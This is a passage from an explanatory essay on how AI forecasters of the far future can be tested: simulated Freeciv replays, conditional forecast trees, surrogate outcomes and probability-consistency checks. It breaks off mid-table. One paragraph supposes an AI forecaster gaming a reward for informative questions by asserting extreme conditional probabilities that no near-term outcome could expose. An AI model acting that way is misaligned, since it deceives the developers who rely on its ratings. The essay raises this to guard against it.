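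Vintage models are also much weaker than the AI forecasters people want to use now. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. This is partly because old text has to be scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They think enough old text exists to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, which is still far behind today's models. Even if talkie forecast poorly decades ahead, a better model might still do it well.

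### Replaying a game a thousand times

Simulated worlds avoid some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had the computer play eight games, each with five civilisations, and paused them at turn 60. They gave AI forecasters a written report on each game so far and asked what would happen by later turns, up to turn 210. They then continued each game from that point 1,000 times, with different random events.

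If a civilisation loses its capital in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability is about 30%. Testers can therefore compare a forecast f with the true probability q instead of with a single outcome. The score is

(f − q)²

which is the expected Brier score with the unavoidable part, q(1 − q), removed. Telling a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60% took about 340 questions when each had only one outcome. With 1,000 replays, one question is enough, because the estimate of q has a standard error of only about 1.4 percentage points.

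Replays make rare events much easier to study. Distinguishing a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes 16,000 to 32,000 trials. Lee and colleagues also used Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, which can replay ten game years in about a ninth of a second. At that speed, a single processor core could run 32,000 replays in about an hour.

The AI forecasters did badly at predicting Freeciv games. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. None did better than the base rate, meaning how often the same thing happened in the other games. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities was 0.19 for the models and 0.47 for the base rate. The base rate had an advantage because the models couldn't see the other games. Lee and colleagues also ran the models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

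This result is still discouraging for forecasts of the year 2500, because the best guide to one Freeciv world was what had happened in similar worlds, and we have only one human history.

The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. For Freeciv events with an average probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Some of this was unavoidable, because Lee and colleagues chose these questions after seeing which events were rare, and the reports left out details that affected the answer. But a forecaster who made the same mistake about a 2% risk per decade and called it 13% would estimate the total risk by 2500 at 99.9% instead of 62%.

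### When better models do worse

Forecasts of quantities, such as how many cities a civilisation will have, also got worse further into the future. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) found in *ForecastBench-Sim* that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, models' forecast ranges had 4.8 times as much error 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models can give less accurate forecast ranges on the same kind of question. The table shows the correlation between a model's general ability and the accuracy of its ranges, so a negative number means that more capable models did worse.

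| Data | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | +0.67 (30 turns) | −0.42 (210 turns) |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

Merrill and colleagues think that better models detect accelerating growth sooner and extend it further, so they make larger errors when the growth stops. Better models also made larger errors on simulated epidemics, but not on series that grew steadily before a similar crash. A Claude model forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it still extended the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

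The later Freeciv study, with 1,000 replays, did not find this reversal. More capable models did better at every horizon, though the longest was only 150 turns. The study also found that models usually set the top of their ranges too low for both Freeciv and measles. Both findings could be true of measles, since a model can be slightly too low in most seasons and lose most of its points in the few where it is far too high. For Freeciv, the difference may come from the choice of games and questions or from the longer horizon.

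If the reversal is real, it matters for cosmic allocation because settlement spreading from star to star could grow quickly for centuries and then stop. The models with the best short-range records might be the most likely to forecast that the growth will continue indefinitely.

### What carries over from a game

Models that do well in simulated worlds tend to do well on some real questions too. Lee and colleagues found that models' results across the simulations correlated at 0.90 with rankings on FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on prediction markets, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of this could reflect general ability. After adjusting for it, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested eleven models on Freeciv and found that their scores tracked real forecasting leaderboards more closely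 than they tracked general ability.

Those leaderboards cover months, so they can't show that success 150 turns into a game predicts success centuries into the real future. But simulations can expose faults that would matter in any forecast, such as ranges that are too narrow or small probabilities that are too high. A forecaster who makes these mistakes in a simple world with fixed rules probably also makes them when forecasting the year 2500. Alexander points out that testers can also load a saved game, change only one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with real history.

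Knowledge of the game itself is much less likely to carry over. In Freeciv, a player can win by sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, but how often that happens depends on numbers the programmers chose. The game's list of technologies is fixed and its computer players follow set rules, whereas real governments and AI systems can adapt and invent. Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill against such opponents may not transfer to a world with human-like opponents.

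Models have probably also read about Freeciv's rules during training, but no one knows how interstellar politics would work. Lee and colleagues suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves. That would be closer to forecasting who will control 5,000 star systems, though the testers would still have to invent the unfamiliar world.

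## Using questions that resolve sooner

Researchers cannot replay the real future as they can a simulated world. To get earlier evidence about 2500, they can ask an intermediate question, such as whether the main spacefaring powers will sign a binding treaty on space resources by 2050.

### From a treaty to the year 2500

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI forecaster gives the treaty a 30% chance. It also gives a 20% chance that a single authority will control most nearby star systems in 2500 if there is a treaty, and an 80% chance if there isn't. These last two figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given another.

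The law of total probability weights each conditional probability by the chance of its condition:

P(control) = P(treaty) × P(control, given a treaty) + P(no treaty) × P(control, given no treaty)

= 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

The forecaster should therefore say 62% today. In 2050 it should lower its forecast to 20% if there is a treaty, or raise it to 80% if there isn't. The possible fall of 42 points is bigger than the possible rise of 18 but less likely, and the two balance out (0.3 × 42 = 0.7 × 18). They have to balance, because a forecaster that expected its forecast to rise on average should raise it now.

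If the forecaster's probabilities are right, its expected Brier score on the 2500 question is p(1 − p), which is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236, today. After 2050 it will be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, whether or not there is a treaty. The treaty question therefore removes about 32% of the uncertainty 450 years before the outcome.

### What the treaty's resolution can test

If there is no treaty by 2050, the forecaster's 30% gets a Brier score of 0.09, but its 20% and 80% get no score. The table compares this forecaster, A, with forecaster B, which predicts that a treaty would create a powerful central body and make single control more likely.

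| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty by 2050 | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of single control, given a treaty | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of single control, given no treaty | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of single control, overall | 62% | 38% |
| Brier score if there is no treaty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Forecast for 2500 after no treaty | 80% | 20% |

A and B start 24 percentage points apart and end up 60 points apart, but their scores are identical. Each of them can use the answer in 2050 to update their forecast for 2500, but it gives nobody else a reason to prefer one forecaster over the other.

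One of each forecaster's conditional probabilities can never be scored. If there is no treaty, someone in 2500 could score A's 80% but not the 20%, which was conditional on a treaty.

Adding intermediate questions helps a little. For example, asking whether a treaty signed by 2050 would still be in force in 2100 would test part of the link between the treaty and the outcome in 2500. But the last question in the chain would still resolve in 2500, and nobody alive today is likely to see more than the first one or two resolve.

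### How long the treaty would have to last

Even before the outcome is known, we can work out what would have to be true for the conditional probabilities to make sense. Suppose the treaty completely prevents single control while it is in force, and the chance of single control returns to 80% if it lapses. To bring that chance down to 20%, the treaty would need a 75% chance of surviving until 2500, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Its risk of lapsing would therefore have to be at most 0.064% a year for 450 years.

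If the treaty had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it would have about a 1% chance of surviving. The chance of single control would then be 79% with a treaty and 80% without one, and answering the treaty question would remove only about 0.01% of the uncertainty about single control.

A forecaster could defend the 20% by arguing that the treaty would have effects that outlast it, for example by giving many rival powers time to settle nearby systems. In that case, asking about the early settlements directly would be better.

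Forecasters can sometimes use physics to estimate a conditional probability without a track record. For example, if no ship has left for another star by about 2420, the chance of single control of many star systems from Earth is practically zero, because no ship could reach enough of them in time. There is no comparable law for estimating how a treaty in 2050 would affect a government in 2500.

### Finding informative questions

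People still need a way to choose among the thousands of intermediate questions they could ask. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested one method. Their distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Most interviews covered three dates, originally 2030, 2050 and 2070. The results form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and shows how the probability of extinction changes along each branch. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with detailed rules for resolving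 them.

Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues used these ratings, and ratings from colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a shorter list. They asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question in the final survey. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions.

The measure of a question's worth was its value of information, meaning how much the forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. It uses entropy, which for a probability p is

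H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the forecaster is certain. In the treaty example it is 0.958 today and 0.722 after the treaty question resolves, so the question removes 25% of it. (The earlier figure of 32% used the Brier score to measure uncertainty.)

The real questions did much worse than the imaginary treaty. The table shows the average share of uncertainty that some of them would remove, according to each group.

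| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting or similar | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, there is no general AI that experts consider aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The experts also expected to learn more from questions that resolve later. On average, they expected questions resolving in 2050 or 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with only 0.6% for questions resolving by 2030 (p = 0.043). If the same is true of cosmic allocation, the questions that resolve soon enough to help us will tend to be the least informative about 2500.

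McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions, which came from interviews, with 10 popular ones from public forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, superforecasters rated the interview questions nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). One platform question, about AI playing chess, scored 0.00% for informativeness.

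The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. Most of them had already done well in the quick round, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because they find it interesting in itself. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the value of one platform question, which asked whether machines will match human intelligence. The experts put its value at 4.2%, the third highest of the 13 questions in their survey, and the superforecasters put it at 0.1%.

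With only eight raters, one person can change a result. The question about AI shutting people out of banking or voting scored well partly because one respondent had a strong opinion, and for every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer. The experts gave extinction an average probability of 17%, and the superforecasters gave it 0.25%. McCaslin and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, but they can't tell whether the groups valued different questions because of their training or because of their views on AI risk.

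The main limitation is that value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. A larger panel would not fix this. Forecasters A and B disagree completely about what a treaty would do, yet both would say that learning the answer to the treaty question would remove 25% of their uncertainty.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their probabilities of extinction change as they predicted. That would show whether people follow their own conditional forecasts, but they could do so and still be wrong. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions from the project to the public in a series that runs until 2100.

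Conditional forecasts can still show where people disagree. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes them as a way to make fuzzy models more legible. Without them, A and B could argue for years about their forecasts of 62% and 38% before realising that they agree about the chance of a treaty and disagree only about its effect.

### How well AI forecasters handle conditions

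An AI forecaster can answer thousands of conditional questions quickly, so it could build much larger trees than an hour's interview allows. It is less clear whether the answers would be good. Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and that those that did badly seemed not to fully understand the concept.

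The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They expected a new benchmark to measure this better within a few months. Alexander gives no figures for the earlier test, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

Asking a model to reason with conditional probabilities can also make its ordinary forecasts worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts. Only one, a superforecaster's prompt based on conditional odds ratios, made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and it reduced accuracy. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle the same prompt better.

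The most detailed recent results come from simulations. Lee and colleagues asked 24 models to forecast games of Freeciv, then told them one true fact about what happened later and asked again. They calculated the correct new probability from those replays of the game in which the fact was true.

When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Updating hurt the forecasts most when the fact and the question were about the same series of figures, where the connection should have been easiest to see.

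A bigger problem was that the models' forecasts were poor to begin with. After learning the fact, their average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to being off by about 34 percentage points. Someone who knew the correct original probability and ignored the new fact would have had an average squared error of 0.015, equivalent to about 12 points. With more reasoning and information, the models could probably do better.

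If the same weaknesses affect forecasts about space, an AI forecaster might correctly predict that a treaty would make single control less likely, but put its probability under a treaty at 70% when it should be 20%. Nobody could detect that mistake before 2500, even if there were a treaty.

### When the treaty is only a symptom

A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for a causal one. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer could be yes even if voting for them doesn't harm the economy, because a bad economy could help them win and then continue.

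The treaty could work the same way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the spacefaring powers will be evenly matched in 2050, and they will sign a treaty if and only if they are. Evenly matched powers end up under a single authority 20% of the time, and unevenly matched ones 80% of the time, whether or not they sign. Forecaster A's numbers are then exactly right, but the treaty has no effect. Persuading unevenly matched powers to sign one would leave the chance of a single authority at 80%.

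In an earlier paper, Lee and colleagues write the two kinds of forecast as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)). P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. In this version of the treaty example, X is the treaty and Y is single control, so P(Y | X) is 20% and P(Y | do(X)) is 62%.

Someone who only wants to know what to expect in 2500 can use the first kind. A signed treaty is good evidence that the powers are evenly matched, so if they sign one, the forecaster should lower its probability of single control. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty needs the second kind. We can't score it directly against real events, because we can't watch the same history with and without the treaty.

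Alexander reports that the researchers' possible solution is to ask about many combinations of conditions. A forecaster could compare futures in which the powers are equally matched, equally rich and equally advanced, and which differ only in whether the powers have a treaty. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

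The forecaster still has to choose the right conditions. If it leaves out the balance of power, the treaty will appear to do more than it does. Including too many conditions is also a mistake. If the treaty works by limiting the number of armed ships, comparing futures with the same number of armed ships would make the treaty look useless.

Simulations can score causal forecasts directly. Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics in four regions of 5,000 people, with and without a vaccine. They asked AI models how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population got a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. For the epidemics without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used the same information.

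This is encouraging for causal questions in general, but models have been trained on epidemiologists' long-running research on vaccines. There is no equivalent literature on how treaties affect interstellar governments.

### Short-term measures of long-term effects

Economists and medical researchers often need to know how something affects an outcome that takes years to arrive. They use surrogates, which are short-term outcomes that stand in for the long-term one. For example, doctors might measure whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours before they know whether it helps patients live longer.

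*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and shows how a treatment affects the surrogates. The second comes from other people, whose long-term outcomes are already known, and shows how the surrogates relate to those outcomes.

Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. This gives the right answer, apart from sampling error, under three assumptions:

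- **Unconfoundedness:** the people who got the treatment were comparable to those who didn't, as they would be if chance decided who got it.
- **Surrogacy:** once you know someone's surrogates and starting characteristics, knowing whether they got the treatment tells you nothing more about their long-term outcome.
- **Comparability:** the surrogates predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

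The surrogacy assumption would fail if smaller classes also taught children social skills that raised their chances of finishing school without raising their test scores. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can't detect such a failure from the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

"The Surrogate Index" could test its method of estimating long-term effects from early results on a job-training programme in California, because nine years of results were available from four places. The test left out the long-term results from Riverside and the records of who had received training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. It combined Riverside's first six quarters of results with the relationship between early and late results in the other three places, and produced estimates close to the programme's real long-term effects. For average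 employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than it would have been from waiting and measuring the effect directly.

Athey and colleagues successfully predicted outcomes at nine years from a year and a half of data, a factor of six. Using results from 2050 to judge forecasts for 2500 would mean going from 24 years to 474, counting from 2026, a factor of about 20. More importantly, they had data from three other places where people had already lived through the nine years, and no such data exist for 2500.

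One proposal is to build a library of surrogates that worked in past studies, so that researchers can reuse them. Companies are in a good position to do this. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more short tests outweighed the greater reliability of long ones. However, there are no past cases of cosmic allocation to check surrogates against.

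Suppose forecasters want to estimate the treaty's effect on whether a single power has control in 2500, and they use the largest power's share of off-Earth industry in 2100 as a surrogate. The first assumption would require the powers that sign the treaty to be comparable to those that don't. The second would require the treaty to affect control in 2500 only through the share of industry in 2100. The third would require the link between industry and control to be the same among the stars as in the history the forecasters learned it from.

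Companies sometimes use an even simpler surrogate. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-term effect on a measure from the short-term effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. For cosmic allocation, this would mean assuming that whoever holds most of the solar system's industry in 2100 will hold a similar share of the nearby stars in 2500. That could be true if early advantages last, but the conversion factor would be a guess.

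### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested drugs on people who had survived heart attacks. Survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed.

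In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The surrogacy assumption failed, probably because the drugs caused dangerous heart rhythms of their own, which affected survival in a way that counting extra heartbeats did not measure.

A treaty could fail in a similar way. It might keep off-Earth industry evenly divided in 2100, as its supporters hoped, by creating an armed inspectorate with access to every settlement. If the inspectorate later took control, the treaty would have caused the outcome it was meant to prevent. Until then, anyone tracking only the division of industry would have thought the treaty was working.

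Hidden causes can produce the same reversal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that if something unmeasured affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes, a surrogate can make a treatment look better than it is. A change to a website could increase use now but make people more likely to leave later. Suppose well-governed regions have historically had both divided industries and lasting independence. A forecaster who overlooked the quality of government would expect too much from a treaty that only divided industry.

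*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method for cases with unmeasured causes like these, but any such method needs data on the long-term outcome from at least one setting. Using several surrogates reduces the chance of missing an important route, so forecasters could track the inspectorate's weapons, the number of independent shipbuilders and the division of industry together. They would still have to guess how much weight to give each.

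### Proxies that people can manipulate

A surrogate can also stop working because people know that decisions depend on it. The Netflix study lists clickbait as one reason short-term and long-term effects differ. If a company rewards staff for clicks, they can write misleading headlines that get more clicks this week but annoy readers in the long run.

Suppose governments let companies send ships to other stars as long as no company owns more than 20% of off-Earth industry. One owner could divide its holdings among six companies that look independent. Ownership might have been a good guide to control before the rule, when nobody had a reason to hide who was in control, but a poor one afterwards. Likewise, diplomats who wanted credit for a treaty by 2050 could weaken it until every power would sign. The treaty question would then resolve yes, even though A's 20% probability was for a treaty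 that restrains its members.

Detailed resolution rules would help, such as rules that require inspections and penalties. Forecasters could also keep a few proxies out of the official rules and check whether these still move with the official ones. For example, if registered ownership stays divided but all the companies start buying their ships from one supplier, the official figure may no longer measure what it used to.

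An AI forecaster could game value of information too. If its developers rewarded it for proposing informative questions and let it rate them itself, it could say that single control was impossible with a treaty and certain without one. Learning whether there was a treaty would then seem to remove all uncertainty about single control in 2500, and no outcome before 2500 would expose the exaggeration. McCaslin and colleagues offered interviewees $1,000 for the most valuable questions, but had other people judge the questions. Developers could similarly have separate AI forecasters rate each question, though forecasters built on the same model might share the same mistakes.

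## Checking whether forecasts are consistent with one another

Suppose someone asks an AI forecaster for the chance that a single authority will control most nearby star systems in 2500, and it answers 62%. In a separate session, someone else asks for the chance that no single authority will control most of them, and it answers 55%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 117%, so we know today that at least one of them is wrong.

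Consistency checks test whether forecasts contradict one another. They don't require knowing the outcome, so they work as well for forecasts about the year 2500 as for forecasts about next month. A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys all the rules of probability.

### Ten rules

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on ten rules. The table shows seven of them, each with forecasts that break it. "Treaty" means a binding treaty on space resources by 2050, and "control" means that a single authority controls most nearby star systems in 2500.

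| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Control 62%, no control 55% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | Control 62%, the same in other words 50% |
| Consequence | If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely as A | Control 30%, anyone settles another star system by 2500 25% |
| And | A and B together are no likelier than either alone, and at least as likely as their sum minus 100% | Treaty 30%, treaty and control 35% |
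| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | Treaty 30%, control 62%, at least one of them 95% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | Treaty 30%, control given a treaty 20%, both 15% |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | Treaty 30%, control 20% with a treaty and 80% without, control overall 50% |

The last two rows should have 6% for both events and 62% for control overall. Of the three remaining rules, one extends the conditional rule to a chain of three events, and the other two relate the probability of "A or B" to the probabilities of its parts.

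The conditional rules are especially useful for the distant future, because a forecast about the year 2500 usually depends on several steps, such as settling the region and then bringing it under a single authority.

### How much a trader could win

Forecasts of 50% and 51% for the same question are inconsistent, but the difference hardly matters. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure an inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it.

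Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and prices each ticket at the probability it forecasts. A trader sells it one ticket on control for 62 cents and one on no control for 55 cents. The trader collects $1.17 and later pays out $1 whichever happens, for a guaranteed profit of 17 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make one exactly when the forecasts are incoherent.

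With fixed prices, the trader could make any profit at all by buying more tickets. Paleka and colleagues avoid this by letting trades move the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p gains

ln(p / f) if the event happens

ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)) if it does not

where a negative gain is a loss. In their example, a forecaster gives 70% to a question and 40% to the same question in other words. The trader moves both prices to 55.5%.

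| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First wording, from 70% | −0.2321 | +0.3943 |
| Second wording, from 40% | +0.3275 | −0.2989 |
| Total | +0.0954 | +0.0954 |

The trader profits either way at any price between 52.9% and 57.6%, but the guaranteed profit is largest at 55.5%. That profit, about 0.095, is the arbitrage measure of the contradiction. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a trader could make from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite.

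The logarithms make contradictions near 0% and 100% count for more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its opposite add up to 90%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%. Both pairs are ten points off, but the first gives the trader nearly six times the profit. Even so, a forecaster could give a yearly catastrophe a 0.1% chance in one wording and 1% in another and still pass, because the trader's profit would be only 0.005. Over centuries, those two yearly risks produce very different chances of catastrophe.

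### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers to test whether results on the checks are related to accuracy. They took 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 of those a language model had written from news articles. News articles mostly describe things that happened, so the researchers also had a model change key details to produce questions whose answer would be no. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

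A language model then turned these into sets of related questions, such as A, B and "both A and B". Another step ranked possible pairings by relevance, to avoid unrelated ones such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. The forecasters answered every question separately, so they couldn't use earlier answers to make their forecasts consistent.

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Most answered 5,000 sets of questions. On the platform questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks.

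The next table shows the correlation between forecasters' average inconsistency, as measured by arbitrage, and their Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
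| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best on both sets of questions, which is encouraging for forecasts that depend on long chains of events. But the comparison covers at most 15 forecasters, and several of them are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 15 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 would run from about 0.16 to 0.86.

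Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Paleka and colleagues found that models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, not much lower than the correlations for all ten checks together. The results also depend on the measure. On the platform questions, the correlation for expected evidence rose from 0.20 to 0.77 when they used a second measure, which allows for random noise in each forecast.

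### Making forecasts consistent afterwards

The trader's price of 55.5% is also a natural compromise between 70% and 40%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its original answer with the trader's price. They could repeat this on the new answers up to four times.

The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, especially negation, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

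The trader's prices are guaranteed to beat the original forecasts only on the total over both wordings. If the event happens, someone who only wanted an answer to the first wording would have done better with the original 70%. Adjusting helps with the question people care about only if the answers to the related questions contain useful information, and the model may have answered those worse.

Improving accuracy seems to help consistency more than improving consistency helps accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 forecasting questions generated from news. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities, and report that it also improved greatly on Paleka and colleagues' long-range consistency checks.

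Those long-range checks use 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028, combined into 3,000 sets. One set covers whether the United States will regulate the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will have a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. Once the questions resolve, anyone who has kept models' answers from 2024 can check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate at forecasting about three years ahead.

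### Newer models

The models in that experiment are now at least two years old. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model was given 60 days of a stock's returns and answered questions about the next day's return, which could fall in one of four ranges. The models answered all 14 possible questions about those ranges and their combinations, each in a separate session.

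Andrews and Sarkar use a different arbitrage measure, the largest profit a trader can guarantee for each dollar staked at fixed prices. In one case the model gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the next, and 81.67% to the two together, instead of their sum, 78.33%. A trader who splits a dollar equally among three bets gains a third of the gap, or about 1.1 cents.

This profit also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, counting only the forecast that has to change most. In the example, changing each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction.

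The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released in August 2025, with an average profit of 0.002. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by accuracy gave a very similar order to ranking them by coherence (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, which would make them both more coherent and more accurate, so the true relationship between coherence and accuracy could be weaker.

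Andrews and Sarkar then studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. The model contradicted itself more when the prompt asked about two stocks jointly or included a news headline. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also made its answers more incoherent, by about ten times in the worst case. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

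Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency. This helps produce usable forecasts, but it is a poor test of a forecaster because a model given all the questions together can make its numbers add up without any information about the subject. Someone checking forecasts about the year 2500 should therefore ask the related questions in separate sessions.

They also asked about the return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead. Average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about three to four times the next-day figure, with no increase between 2 and 10 years. The longer prompts may explain some of the difference. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on questions centuries ahead, although nothing prevents it.

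### Comparing forecasts for 2100, 2300 and 2500

Forecasts for different dates must also be consistent. If a question asks whether something will have happened by a date, the probability can't be lower for a later date, because anything that has happened by 2300 has also happened by 2500. Paleka and colleagues mention a related check for quantities as a possible extension. For example, the chance that people will have settled at least 5,000 star systems by 2500 can't be higher than the chance that they will have settled at least 1,000.

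This rule doesn't apply directly to the year-2500 question, which asks who is in control on a particular date. An authority could control most nearby systems in 2300 and collapse before 2500. But the forecasts for the two dates still constrain each other:

P(control in 2500) = P(control in 2300) × P(it lasts) + P(no control in 2300) × P(it arises later)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an authority will be in control in 2500, counting one that loses control and regains it by then. Asked separately, it gives a 30% chance that an authority will be in control in 2300, and a 90% chance that such an authority would also be in control in 2500. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the last two imply a chance of at least 27% (30% × 90%) for 2500.

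A forecast can also conflict with physics. Controlling a majority of the systems requires reaching out to about 79 light years, and even a ship that left today at the speed of light would not get that far until about 2105. A forecaster that gives a 2% chance that a single actor will control a majority in 2100 has therefore made a mistake, regardless of its political assumptions.

Forecasts for several dates also imply hazard rates. If F₁ is the probability that an event will have happened by one date, and F₂ is the probability for a date n years later, the average yearly hazard in between is

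1 − ((1 − F₂) / (1 − F₁))^(1/n)

The table applies this to a catastrophe that would rule out any interstellar authority, starting from 2026.

| Forecaster's view | By 2100 | By 2300 | By 2500 | Hazard to 2100 | Hazard 2100–2300 | Hazard 2300–2500 |
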